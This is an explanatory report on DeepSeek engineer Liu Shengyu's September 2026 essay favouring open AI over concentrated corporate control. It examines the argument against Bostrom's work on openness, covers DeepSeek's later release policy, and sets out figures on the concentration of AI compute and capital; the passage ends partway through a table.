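# A DeepSeek engineer's case for open AI against monopoly: the September 2026 argument and DeepSeek's release strategy

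## Who is Liu Shengyu, and what did he publish in September 2026?

Liu Shengyu (刘胜与) is an engineer at DeepSeek, a Chinese company that develops AI models and publishes them for anyone to download. In September 2026 he posted a personal essay on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. Most of it is about his work, writing very fast code for AI chips. In the closing paragraphs he described a future in which a few technology companies control most resources and only a small minority can use the best AI. He argued that the most advanced AI should instead go to everyone, openly and cheaply, and said this belief was why he stayed at DeepSeek. The essay reached a large audience in China within two days, and the foreign press covered it mainly as an attack on two American competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI.

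### DeepSeek and the basic terms

DeepSeek became widely known outside China in January 2025 with its R1 model, which Goldman (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, ranked with the top models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of the company by leading its June 2026 funding round himself. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. The company publishes tools as well as models. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, open-source software for running models, which Wright (2026), in *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, thought could draw more American businesses towards Chinese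 models.

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download and run the weights, but usually doesn't release the training data or the full training code. Liu and most journalists call such models "open source." The developer of a closed model also keeps the weights private, so everyone else has to use it through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets software send requests to a model running on someone else's machines. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models this way. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

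Developers need compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips, to train a model and then to run it to produce answers, which is called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, units often shorter than a word, and developers charge by the token.

Liu specialises in kernels (算子 in Chinese, which some English reports translate as "operator"), small, heavily optimised programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. One such operation is attention, which calculates how much the other tokens in a text matter to each token. *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*, a column by 字母榜 on the Chinese technology site DoNews, explains that the same calculation can run several times faster or slower depending on how the programmer divides it up and in what order the chip fetches data from memory. A good attention kernel therefore lets the same chips produce more answers, so an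 engineer who writes one directly affects how cheaply a company can offer its model.

### Liu's career

Liu entered Peking University in 2021 as a member of its Turing Class, an elite undergraduate group in computer science. He captained the university's supercomputing team, which finished in the top two at international student competitions, according to Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year*. As a student, he worked on DistServe, a system for serving large models to many users, and wrote and published swiftLLM, a small inference engine. He joined DeepSeek in April 2025, three months before he graduated, and works in Hangzhou. He turned down doctoral offers from Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, partly for money, according to *DeepSeek工程师发文引热议，算子天才也在思考“转业”* (2026), a profile by Phoenix's technology desk (凤凰网科技) that draws on his older posts.

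*刚写完V4.1主算子就要“转业”*, a profile by 四月 (2026) for AI Frontline, credits Liu with work on three pieces of DeepSeek's software: DeepGEMM, a library for multiplying matrices; the second version of DeepEP, which moves data between chips when a model is too large for one; and the main attention kernel of DeepSeek V4.1, the model the company released in September 2026. DeepSeek published DeepGEMM in February 2025, two months before Liu started there, so he either contributed after its release or worked with the company before formally joining.

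Liu limited the last of these credits in a footnote to the essay, explaining that "main attention" covers only the multi-query attention with a head dimension of 512. Attention runs in parallel "heads", each of which compares tokens in its own way. In the multi-query form, all the heads share one stored record of the text, which saves memory, and each head represents a token as a list of 512 numbers. A separate component, the indexer, first picks out the most important tokens. Liu noted that colleagues wrote the indexer with their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. Some Chinese outlets called Liu the head of kernels at DeepSeek, including 三言财经 in *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026), though he claims no such post in the essay.

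### "I Have to Bury My Talent in Yesterday"

Liu posted the essay, 我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天, at 00:26 Chinese time on 14 September. *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*, a report by 龙 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reprints it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article by Zhang (2026) for the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates the key passages into English and dates the post to 13 September because it was still that day in the United States.

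Liu begins with the speed of change. The first ChatGPT could handle only a few thousand tokens at once. Models that reason before they answer came two years later, and agents followed a year and a half after that. Progress was as fast in his own field. A year earlier, AI could look up documentation for him, read code and find bugs. Now it could read a kernel at every level down to the chip's machine code, measure how long each instruction stalled, and speed the kernel up unaided. He expects that in another six months to a year, AI will probably write kernels as good as his or better. He offers no test or benchmark for this, only his own judgement, though few people are better placed to judge it.

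He knows that if the forecast is right, his work will hasten his own replacement, because better kernels let DeepSeek train its next model faster. He carries on partly because he enjoys it. A faster kernel excites him as a new record excites a speedrunner, someone who plays video games against the clock. But his main reason is that he thinks stopping would achieve nothing. Even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would still advance and end his trade. He writes that he would rather not fall to a revolution, but if one must come, he wants to be the person who carries it out.

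Liu expects his work to shift from writing kernels to steering the agents that write them, but he does not expect to lose his job. He likens the new work to piloting a mecha, one of the giant robots of Japanese animation. Until now, the work he enjoyed and was good at was more or less what the industry wanted. The industry now wants people who can produce fast kernels with AI. He compares his situation to that of a master knitter who sells sweaters to all the rich families of the district and loves the slow afternoons at the window, until someone invents a machine that knits as well and far faster. The knitter will still get more out of the machine than the neighbours do, but will lose those afternoons. Liu adds that he once cried when he moved out of a flat he had rented for a year, and that giving up his old way of working is harder.

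A shorter part is about other people. Most students who can have an AI finish an eight-hour programming assignment in minutes, for a few cents, will do so, and he worries that they will never learn to organise code or design a system. An engineer without those skills can use AI to produce bad code several times faster than before. He ends this part by asking, without answering, whether power will matter more than technical skill or intelligence in future society.

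The next three paragraphs, short ones in a text of about three thousand characters, made the essay famous. Liu writes that society may drift towards one of two extremes: communism, in which AI frees production and living standards rise, or *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city controlled by giant corporations. Zhang's translation includes an aside, missing from the Wallstreetcn copy, in which Liu stops after one sentence on communism for fear that the post would not get past the censors. In the second future, a few technology companies control most resources, a tiny minority uses the most advanced AI, and everyone else has weak versions. People then need the strongest AI to move up in society, but only those at the top have it.

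He invites readers to guess which future would follow if Anthropic held the world's most advanced AI forever. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply frontier AI openly and cheaply. He especially does not want Anthropic to control it, and compares that prospect, "to put it dramatically", with Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. DeepSeek, by contrast, researches AI that is powerful, fast and accessible to everyone, and publishes that research. He hopes this may pull the world back a little from the *2077* end, which is why he chose the company and stayed.

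### The follow-up of 15 September

Liu had not expected the attention, and he thought much of it had gone to the wrong part of what he wrote. On the evening of 15 September he posted a supplementary note, most of which 龙 also reprints. He wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye to the time when he wrote kernels by hand, not to express fear of unemployment, still less to stress how open DeepSeek is and how unlikeable Anthropic is. Most of the note describes the quiet of typing every line himself and the satisfaction of beating well-known kernels, including Nvidia's own. He imagines that people will one day program for sport, as they now throw javelins for sport rather than to hunt. He wanted to preserve the memory for himself ten or twenty years from now.

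He dealt with the controversial paragraphs at the end. He wrote that they were ramblings, not the centre of the essay, and that they gave his personal views rather than the position of any company he works for, according to a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha on 网易's *“不希望Anthropic掌握最先进的人工智能”，DeepSeek工程师回应爆火长文* (2026). Liu thus played the passage down without withdrawing it, and made clear that he speaks for himself, even where he writes "we" about DeepSeek's research. He described himself as optimistic about the progress of AI, fairly optimistic about his own place in society, and pessimistic about whether people will still be able to settle down and do one thing seriously. He will keep writing kernels and bringing agents into the work.

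### Readers' reactions and DeepSeek's silence

By Liu's count, the essay had well over a hundred thousand reads on WeChat by the time of the follow-up. It had also topped the trending list on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and started a discussion on X. 字母榜 reports that some readers asked what prompt had produced the essay, and that Liu replied he had written it by hand.

Zhang found overwhelmingly supportive comments on Zhihu, on the social network Xiaohongshu and beneath the post. People praised DeepSeek's inclusive vision and dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". This is one journalist's reading rather than a count, and people who comment on an engineer's personal blog are likely to support the engineer. Zhang also lists sympathetic press coverage in Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai.

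As of 18 September, according to Zhang, DeepSeek had neither spoken up for Liu nor asked him to take the post down, and it was still online. Some readers still saw the essay as a corporate move. A Guancha commentary, 网易's *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), quotes one who thought that the makers of Chinese models had begun to hit back at Anthropic and had sent an engineer to do it instead of the public relations department. DeepSeek's silence doesn't support that reading, and Liu's follow-up contradicts it.

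### What the press added

Much of the coverage attributed to Liu things he had not written, the biggest being criticism of a proposed AI slowdown. On 12 September, two days before the post, Amodei had proposed pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast frontier capabilities grow, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had voiced support, as Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) recounts. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, then headlined its story on Liu "DeepSeek AI engineer slams Anthropic, OpenAI over pacing calls". Antipov (2026), in *Гитлер с атомной бомбой. В DeepSeek так описали монополию на ИИ*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, wrote that Liu sharply opposed slowing AI down, and 字母榜 wrote that he was attacking a "slowdown consensus" among the American executives.

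Liu's essay does not discuss Amodei's proposed slowdown. His closest remark is that his own slacking would not hold other companies back, which concerns one engineer's choice rather than an agreement among firms. Given the essay's date and his particular dislike of Anthropic, he may well have had the proposal in mind, but that is a guess.

Some press reports also added a nationality to Liu's warning. The Spanish news agency EFE, in *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026), reported that he warned against the concentration of advanced AI in the hands of American companies. Liu writes of "a few technology companies" without giving their country, though the inference is easy to make because the two firms he names, Anthropic and OpenAI, are both American. *Ingeniero de DeepSeek advierte sobre el peligro del monopolio de la IA* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster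 RT en Español, went further and said that he accused the two firms of trying to monopolise advanced AI. Liu says that he does not trust them to share their AI, which is milder than accusing them of a plan.

A South Korean report made the opposite error. 박 (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*, wrote that Liu foresaw a dystopia if a few technology companies "such as DeepSeek" controlled AI resources. Liu mentions DeepSeek only as a remedy, and its name appears neither in that part of the essay nor in the passage the report goes on to quote.

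Liu does not say which "resources" (资源) he means, but other writers did. Antipov specified computing resources, knowledge and technological influence, while the Guancha commentary on 网易 refers to giant computing centres and data locked away by multinational technology firms and "capital oligarchs". These are reasonable guesses at what a few companies might control, but they are the journalists' guesses, so checking Liu's claim against figures on chips or investment tests only an interpretation of it. Antipov was more careful in telling readers that the opinion was Liu's own, not DeepSeek's, and that Liu had not accused Anthropic of behaving like the Nazis.

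Yicai Global's English-language report for foreign readers omitted the whole passage and covered only the forecast about kernels, which is closer to what Liu later said the essay was about. The word "monopoly", by which his argument became known, came from the coverage, and the Chinese term, 垄断, does not appear in the essay. Liu describes control by a few companies and, in his question to the reader, a permanent lead for one company.

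## What exactly is the argument, and does it hold together?

Liu left readers to supply some of the links in his case. Set out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. As AI advances, society may drift towards one of two extremes, "communism" or *Cyberpunk 2077*.
2. If a few technology companies control most resources, only a tiny minority will be able to use the best AI.
3. People will need the best AI to rise in society, but only those already at the top will have it, so the division will sustain itself.
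4. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply frontier AI openly and cheaply.
5. Frontier AI should go to everyone, openly and cheaply.
6. DeepSeek researches such AI and publishes it, which may pull the world back a little from the *2077* end.

The "if" in the second step was added to Liu's argument. In the Wallstreetcn text, he lists corporate control and narrow access side by side as features of one future. He also states his belief in open AI before his distrust of the two companies, so the distrust is his reason for thinking they won't make AI open, not his reason for wanting it to be open.

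### Two futures that are not opposites

Liu describes "communism" in a single sentence, in which AI greatly frees the productive forces (a Marxist term for the labour, tools and knowledge with which a society produces things) and living standards clearly rise. Marxists define communism mainly by common ownership and the end of classes, and Liu mentions neither. The aside in Zhang's translation suggests that he may have cut himself short for fear of the censors. The Chinese site Huxiu reprinted Liu's follow-up, *对《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》的补充说明* (2026), under his online name, intlsy. According to Huxiu's summary, he thought some readers had read too much about censorship into those few words.

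Liu describes the other future mostly in terms of who gets what. 字母榜 explains that in the game, corporations such as Arasaka keep private armies and decide how the city runs. The elite get the best products, while most residents live in squalor with shoddy implants. Liu's version includes the corporate control and the unequal technology but not the armies. He adds that the few with the best AI come close to "machine ascension" (机械飞升), which roughly means using machines to rise far above ordinary human ability.

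Liu's communist future depends on how much a society produces and his *2077* future on how it shares the results, so a country could have both. AI might make nearly everyone richer while a few companies owned it and kept the best models for a small group. That country would fit both Liu's sentence on communism and most of his description of *2077*. His defenders could reply that he meant communism in the usual sense, with common ownership, which would make the two futures opposites. But published weights would bring that future only slightly closer, because they give people a copy of a model and leave the chips, data centres and companies with their present owners.

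Other Chinese writers had already drawn a similar contrast. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, features a commentary by the editors of the journal *Beijing Cultural Review*. They contrast an American path driven by runaway tech capital with DeepSeek's "human-centered" path, built on open source. Unlike the editors, Liu does not tie either of his futures to a country.

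### Do few companies mean few users?

A few companies can control a product that billions of people use, as with search engines and phone operating systems. A company that has spent heavily on training a model has good reason to sell it widely, because serving one more customer costs little compared with training. Competition also pushes prices down, but Liu shifts from describing "a few" companies, which might compete with each other, to asking about one company that leads forever and so has no serious rival.

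Even if chips and capital are concentrated in a few companies, the conclusion that few people will have access to the best models depends on a further assumption, that a company gains more by withholding its best model than by selling it. A model that could design medicines or trade shares better than any rival might earn more if the company used it internally than if it sold access by the token. The company might also set a high price to limit use, because inference on the largest models ties up scarce chips, or withhold the model as too dangerous. Liu mentions none of these possibilities. The first should worry his readers most, because as models improve and do more of the work by themselves, their owners have less need of customers to put them to use.

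### The closed loop

Liu calls the trap a 死循环, a programmer's term for an infinite loop, because you need the strongest AI to move up a class and must already have moved up to get it. The trap holds only if AI matters more than other ways of getting ahead, such as education, savings or luck, and only if the gap between the best AI and everyone else's is large. Liu addresses the second condition by calling the AI that most people would have "very feeble". If ordinary people had models only slightly worse than the best, many could use them to earn enough for something better, and the loop would break. Much of his argument therefore depends on the size of that gap, which he does not estimate.

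Universal access would not guarantee social mobility either. Moving up partly means rising relative to other people, and a tool that everyone has gives nobody an advantage. If everyone had the same frontier model, access would no longer be a barrier, but something else would determine who rises, quite possibly how much inference they could afford. A large company can run a hundred thousand copies of a model for a month, while a student with the same weights may struggle to run one. Liu seems to recognise this problem when he asks, earlier in the essay, whether power will come to matter more than skill or intelligence, but he doesn't connect that question to his remedy.

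### Building, access and gains

When Liu writes of companies that control resources and hold the most advanced AI, he does not distinguish between three things that can be concentrated. The first is the ability to build frontier models. The second is the power to decide who may use a model, at what price and on what terms. The third is the profits and other advantages that come from the model's use. Any of these can be concentrated without the others. A single company might build the best model and a government might order it to serve everyone, or many companies might build good models while most of the profit went to the firm that made their chips.

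Publishing a model's weights changes who decides on access. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can refuse a customer, raise the price, shut out a country or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this to people who have already downloaded the weights. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell what it covers. 刘晓洁 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, a report for the business outlet Yicai, points out that a developer has less control over how people use a model once the weights are out, and that the download does not include the safety filters on the developer's servers. Releasing the weights therefore gives would-be abusers the same independence from the developer as other users.

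Releasing weights has a weaker effect on who can build frontier models. Other developers can study the weights, adapt them to new tasks or train their own models on the model's answers (distillation), but this doesn't give them the chips, data and staff for the next frontier model. DeepSeek's published tools probably help other builders more directly. DeepGEMM, the matrix library Liu contributed to, gets more work out of the same chips, which lowers the cost of training any model that uses it.

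Published weights affect the gains only through the market. Other companies can host the model and compete on price, which moves some of the benefit from the developer to the hosts and users, but data centre owners still charge for the use of their machines.

Liu's remedy therefore addresses his complaint about who can use the best AI much better than his complaint about who controls most resources. Even on access, he asks for AI to be both open and cheap. The two often go together, but a closed company can sell its model cheaply, and an open-weight model may be so large that few people can afford to run it. Publishing a model gives people permanent permission to use it, but they still have to pay for the computing.

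### Why not Anthropic?

Liu offers no evidence against Anthropic or OpenAI. Instead he relies on his question about Anthropic leading forever, which is too easy to answer because a permanent lead for any company, including DeepSeek, would be alarming. He does not say whether the danger is the permanence of the lead or Anthropic itself. If it is the permanence, the world needs strong rivals to the leader, and they could be closed companies. If it is Anthropic, having a better company in the lead might be enough, and readers would want to know why they should trust DeepSeek more.

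According to Zhang, Amodei believes that AI may multiply national power, and that democracies should therefore dominate it and impose export controls on China. A Chinese engineer who knew this would have solid grounds to doubt that Anthropic would supply its best AI to everyone. Liu could have given this reason, and it would explain why he distrusts Anthropic more than OpenAI. But the essay doesn't mention export controls or democracy, so we can only guess whether he had this in mind.

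### "Others would continue anyway"

Liu thinks other companies would end his trade anyway. He concludes that, with everyone so set on destroying themselves, he has no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". 字母榜 compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. A binding agreement would let them reach that better outcome.

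Liu's own reasoning is simpler. He writes that his stopping would make no difference to what happens to him, and does not claim that DeepSeek would lose by stopping while its rivals gained. This is quite plausible for a single engineer, especially if AI will soon write kernels as well as he does. It is less plausible for a leading company, because rivals copy its methods and hurry to match its releases, so they might slow down if it stopped.

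OpenAI announced on 18 November that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, 刘晓洁 reports, and Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Companies in the race can evidently pause, so "no choice" is too strong. These decisions don't show whether their rivals will also slow down or simply catch up, and Liu predicted that they would carry on.

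If this reasoning excuses Liu, it also excuses the people he criticises. An Anthropic engineer can say just as truthfully that DeepSeek and others would continue if Anthropic stopped. Amodei's case for democratic dominance also starts from the idea that the technology is coming and the wrong people must not have it first.

The argument does not excuse how a company takes part in the race. Anthropic does not have to keep its weights private just because others are building AI, so Liu can consistently join the race and still object to closed models. A closed company would answer that income from an exclusive model pays for the next one, so it would drop out of the race if it gave the model away. Liu's only reply in the essay is the example of DeepSeek.

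Liu also seems to contradict himself when he says that his stopping would change nothing, yet hopes his work at DeepSeek will change the world's direction. The two views are compatible if one more open developer may affect who can use powerful AI, even though losing one contributor won't keep it from arriving. Whether DeepSeek has that effect depends on whether others would publish equally good weights if it did not, which is the test Liu applied to his own kernels. Several other companies do publish their weights, and the closer their models come to DeepSeek's, the less difference DeepSeek makes. Liu allows for this by writing that the company may "perhaps" pull the world back "a little", whereas 字母榜 recast open AI as the only rope that could do it.

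### Hitler and the atomic bomb

In Liu's admittedly dramatic comparison, Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be at least as grave as a German bomb. This could be true only if AGI would give its owner overwhelming power, getting it first would matter a great deal, and Anthropic would be about the worst possible owner, but Liu doesn't argue for any of these claims.

Zhang calls it abhorrent to liken anyone not guilty of crimes against humanity to Hitler, "let alone someone with a Jewish mother", meaning Amodei. Zhang adds that Liu probably saw the line as a fair rebuke to Amodei's sweeping accusations against the Chinese system. Liu names Anthropic, not Amodei, and compares how grave two events would be, one involving Anthropic and the other Hitler. But Zhang's objection is logical as well as moral, because the events would be equally grave only if Anthropic would use its power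 in something like the way Hitler would have, and Liu has not accused Anthropic of that.

The comparison to a German bomb also introduces a different fear. In the rest of the passage, Liu fears that a company will keep the best AI from ordinary people, whereas people objected to Hitler having a bomb at all.

The comparison is even weaker as an argument for open release. The Allies responded to the threat by building the bomb first, in secret. If they had published their designs, German physicists could have read them. By the same logic, someone who feared Anthropic as the Allies feared Hitler would want DeepSeek to race ahead and publish nothing, because Anthropic's engineers can download DeepSeek's weights and read its papers like anyone else.

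In his follow-up, Liu returned to the idea of getting there first. According to Huxiu's summary, he hopes a company committed to openness and sharing will build the most powerful AI before "certain companies" do, and that everyone will benefit. He thus wants the Allies' head start without their secrecy, but that lead is hard to keep when a closed rival can combine everything the open company publishes with its own discoveries. The open company could stay ahead if it were much better at research or had far more compute, but publishing its work wouldn't normally help it do so.

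### Bostrom's case for and against openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered almost the same question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before DeepSeek existed. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely. He asked how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to design very advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions empowered by such AI use it for the common good.

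Bostrom agrees with Liu about monopoly. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them can stay close to the frontier. A single developer is then less likely to become powerful enough to monopolise the benefits. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an analysis of which parts of AI research should be open, also wrote that many people were justified in fearing a concentration of the power to create AGI and determine its values.

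But developers who are close together also have less room to delay for safety. Bostrom imagines a working AI that would take another six months to make controllable. A developer with a long lead could wait, but one with rivals just behind would lose the lead by pausing, perhaps to someone less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Safeguards that make the AI slower or weaker create the same problem. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept that.

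Some future technology may make attack much easier than defence. An engineered microbe, for example, could be cheap to make but very expensive to guard against. Bostrom argues that the more independent groups are able to make such a thing, the more likely one of them is to release it eventually. If AI were like the atomic bomb, this would be a reason against giving it to everyone.

He also found benefits in openness. Outside researchers can examine open systems, and they may be less inclined than the builders to fool themselves about safety. Developers who expect a share of the rewards even if they lose the race have less reason to neglect safety. Still, Bostrom judged the tighter race harmful on balance for people mainly concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. People who care most about those alive today may reasonably weigh openness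 differently, because it could bring the benefits of AI sooner. Liu calls the arms race cruel but never considers that publishing frontier models might make it harder for anyone to slow down.

Bostrom's discussion of compute raises a different problem for Liu. When everyone has the algorithms, compute matters more, and it tends to belong to those who are already rich or powerful. Governments can also control it more easily than ideas. Openness would then shift power from companies with secret methods to whoever owns the chips. But if chips were plentiful and only one last idea was missing, a small group could win by adding that idea to what everyone else had published. Bostrom did not know which situation would arise. Frontier training now uses so much compute that the first looks closer to the present. In that situation, open science alone would leave Liu's "few companies" in control of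 most resources.

Published weights do a little better than the code and ideas Bostrom was writing about, because they hold the results of training. People who download them benefit from compute the developer has already paid for, but only for that one model, and they must find their own chips to train a successor.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a later paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, extends the debate to published weights. It lists decentralised control over AI as one advantage of open-sourcing, weighs this against a growing potential for misuse, and examines other ways to reach the same goals. Liu goes straight from the danger of concentration to open release without considering any alternatives. Competition law, public investment in compute, and a legal duty to serve all customers at a regulated price could each achieve part of what he wants.

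### Openness that a company can take back

Bostrom considered a compromise in which a developer publishes freely while AI is relatively harmless and stops when it becomes dangerous. That would avoid much of the harm of a close race at the end, but it would defeat one of the main purposes of openness, because a developer who can stop publishing at any time has not credibly committed to sharing advanced AI.

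OpenAI shows that a company can start with this argument and later keep its best models closed. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of its founders, who argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have it alone. Liu made nearly the same argument eleven years later. By then OpenAI was selling access to its best models without releasing their weights, and Liu named it as one of the two companies he did not trust.

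DeepSeek now puts more conditions on releasing its own models openly. On 3 December 2026 it published a risk policy that reaffirms its commitment to open weights but requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. If a model matches the leading closed models on any of these, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its analysis finds a documented safety margin.

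This rule is strictest for the models that matter most to Liu's argument. He wants everyone to have the most advanced AI, but a DeepSeek model that caught up with the best closed ones would face the company's highest barrier to publication. People who have already downloaded DeepSeek's weights can keep using them, but an ethics committee decides whether to release each new frontier model. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management and teams. 刘晓洁 reports that it may invite outside experts when necessary. Until the committee approves a release, the public depends on DeepSeek's judgement just as it depends on Anthropic's.

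## How concentrated are the compute and capital behind advanced AI?

Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power, and the chip designer Nvidia supplied most of it. If the "resources" in Liu's essay include compute, his picture of a few technology companies in control is close to the truth today. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies he named, are not among the five and rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. At least five American companies and several Chinese ones compete to build frontier models, so model building is less concentrated than chip supply.

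### Where the chips are

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Other estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips and any machines those companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. For May 2025, Epoch AI estimated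 that China had 15% of the performance of the world's chip clusters and the United States about three-quarters. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute.

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated in the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Microsoft has just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to an article on longform.social that draws on Epoch AI's data. Together the five held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

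The companies that train frontier models use much less than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, 0.62 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and recommendation systems on Instagram and similar services.

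DeepSeek has far less compute. In July 2026 a transcript of a four-hour meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked in China. In 凤凰网科技's excerpts, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang says the company has about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If he meant H100s, that is about a thousandth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and OpenAI already had 87 times as much seven months earlier.

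Liang told the investors that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest ones. Those use about 800 billion parameters (individual weights) for each token, he said, while Chinese models use tens of billions. He said that matching the largest models would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips for training alone, not counting research. He saw a gap with the United States in resources but almost none in people.

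He also described his company's achievement as staying within two years of the Americans with a twentieth of their compute. His figure for DeepSeek's total compute implies a smaller fraction, at least compared with OpenAI. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and that half alone was more than 40 times all the compute DeepSeek had in July 2026.

### Where the money is

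In April 2026, Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that hyperscalers were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital investments in AI that year. By August, a *Fortune* opinion piece by Shao and Graylin (2026), *Has the AI race shifted*, put big tech's capital spending at $1 trillion, based on the filings of seven large American companies. The two figures cover different groups of companies, and the second includes spending on things other than AI. Still, Epoch AI independently expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It noted that this spending now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

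Venture capital is even more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. The figure doesn't show how much money established rivals have, because Google and Meta can pay for their laboratories from advertising profits instead.

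The same two companies dominate sales of AI models. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI's was $40 billion in August, according to Bloomberg figures that the asset manager Evli cites. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as those two combined.

Anthropic then went public, announcing on 20 November that it had completed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Reuters reported that the offering raised $93.5 billion after the underwriters exercised their option to buy extra shares (Basil, 2026, *Anthropic IPO haul rises to $93.5 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe*). It was the largest offering in history, ahead of SpaceX's in June. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) put the company's market value at about $1.75 trillion after its first day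 of trading.

Existing shareholders, not Anthropic, sold about $2 billion of that stock. At the same price, Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of shares privately to Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, as listed in 金融界's *Anthropic行使超额配股权 集资金额将达935亿美元* (2026). Including the $65 billion it raised from private investors in May, Anthropic took in over $180 billion, before fees, in less than six months.

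### Monopoly, oligopoly or neither?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so one company with 60% of the market adds 3,600 to the index, while six with 10% each add 600 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated and those between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

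For chips, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows the computing power that each maker shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia had 65.5%, and the other quantities work out at 21.6% for Google, 5.0% for AMD, 4.9% for Amazon and 2.9% for Huawei. The index is therefore:

65.5² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,290 + 467 + 25 + 24 + 8 ≈ 4,800

The same calculation for the other markets gives these results:

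| Market and measure | Largest shares | Index | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips, by compute shipped, late 2025 | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 21.6% | 4,800 | 2.1 |
| The same without Google's and Amazon's chips | Nvidia 89% | 8,000 | 1.2 |
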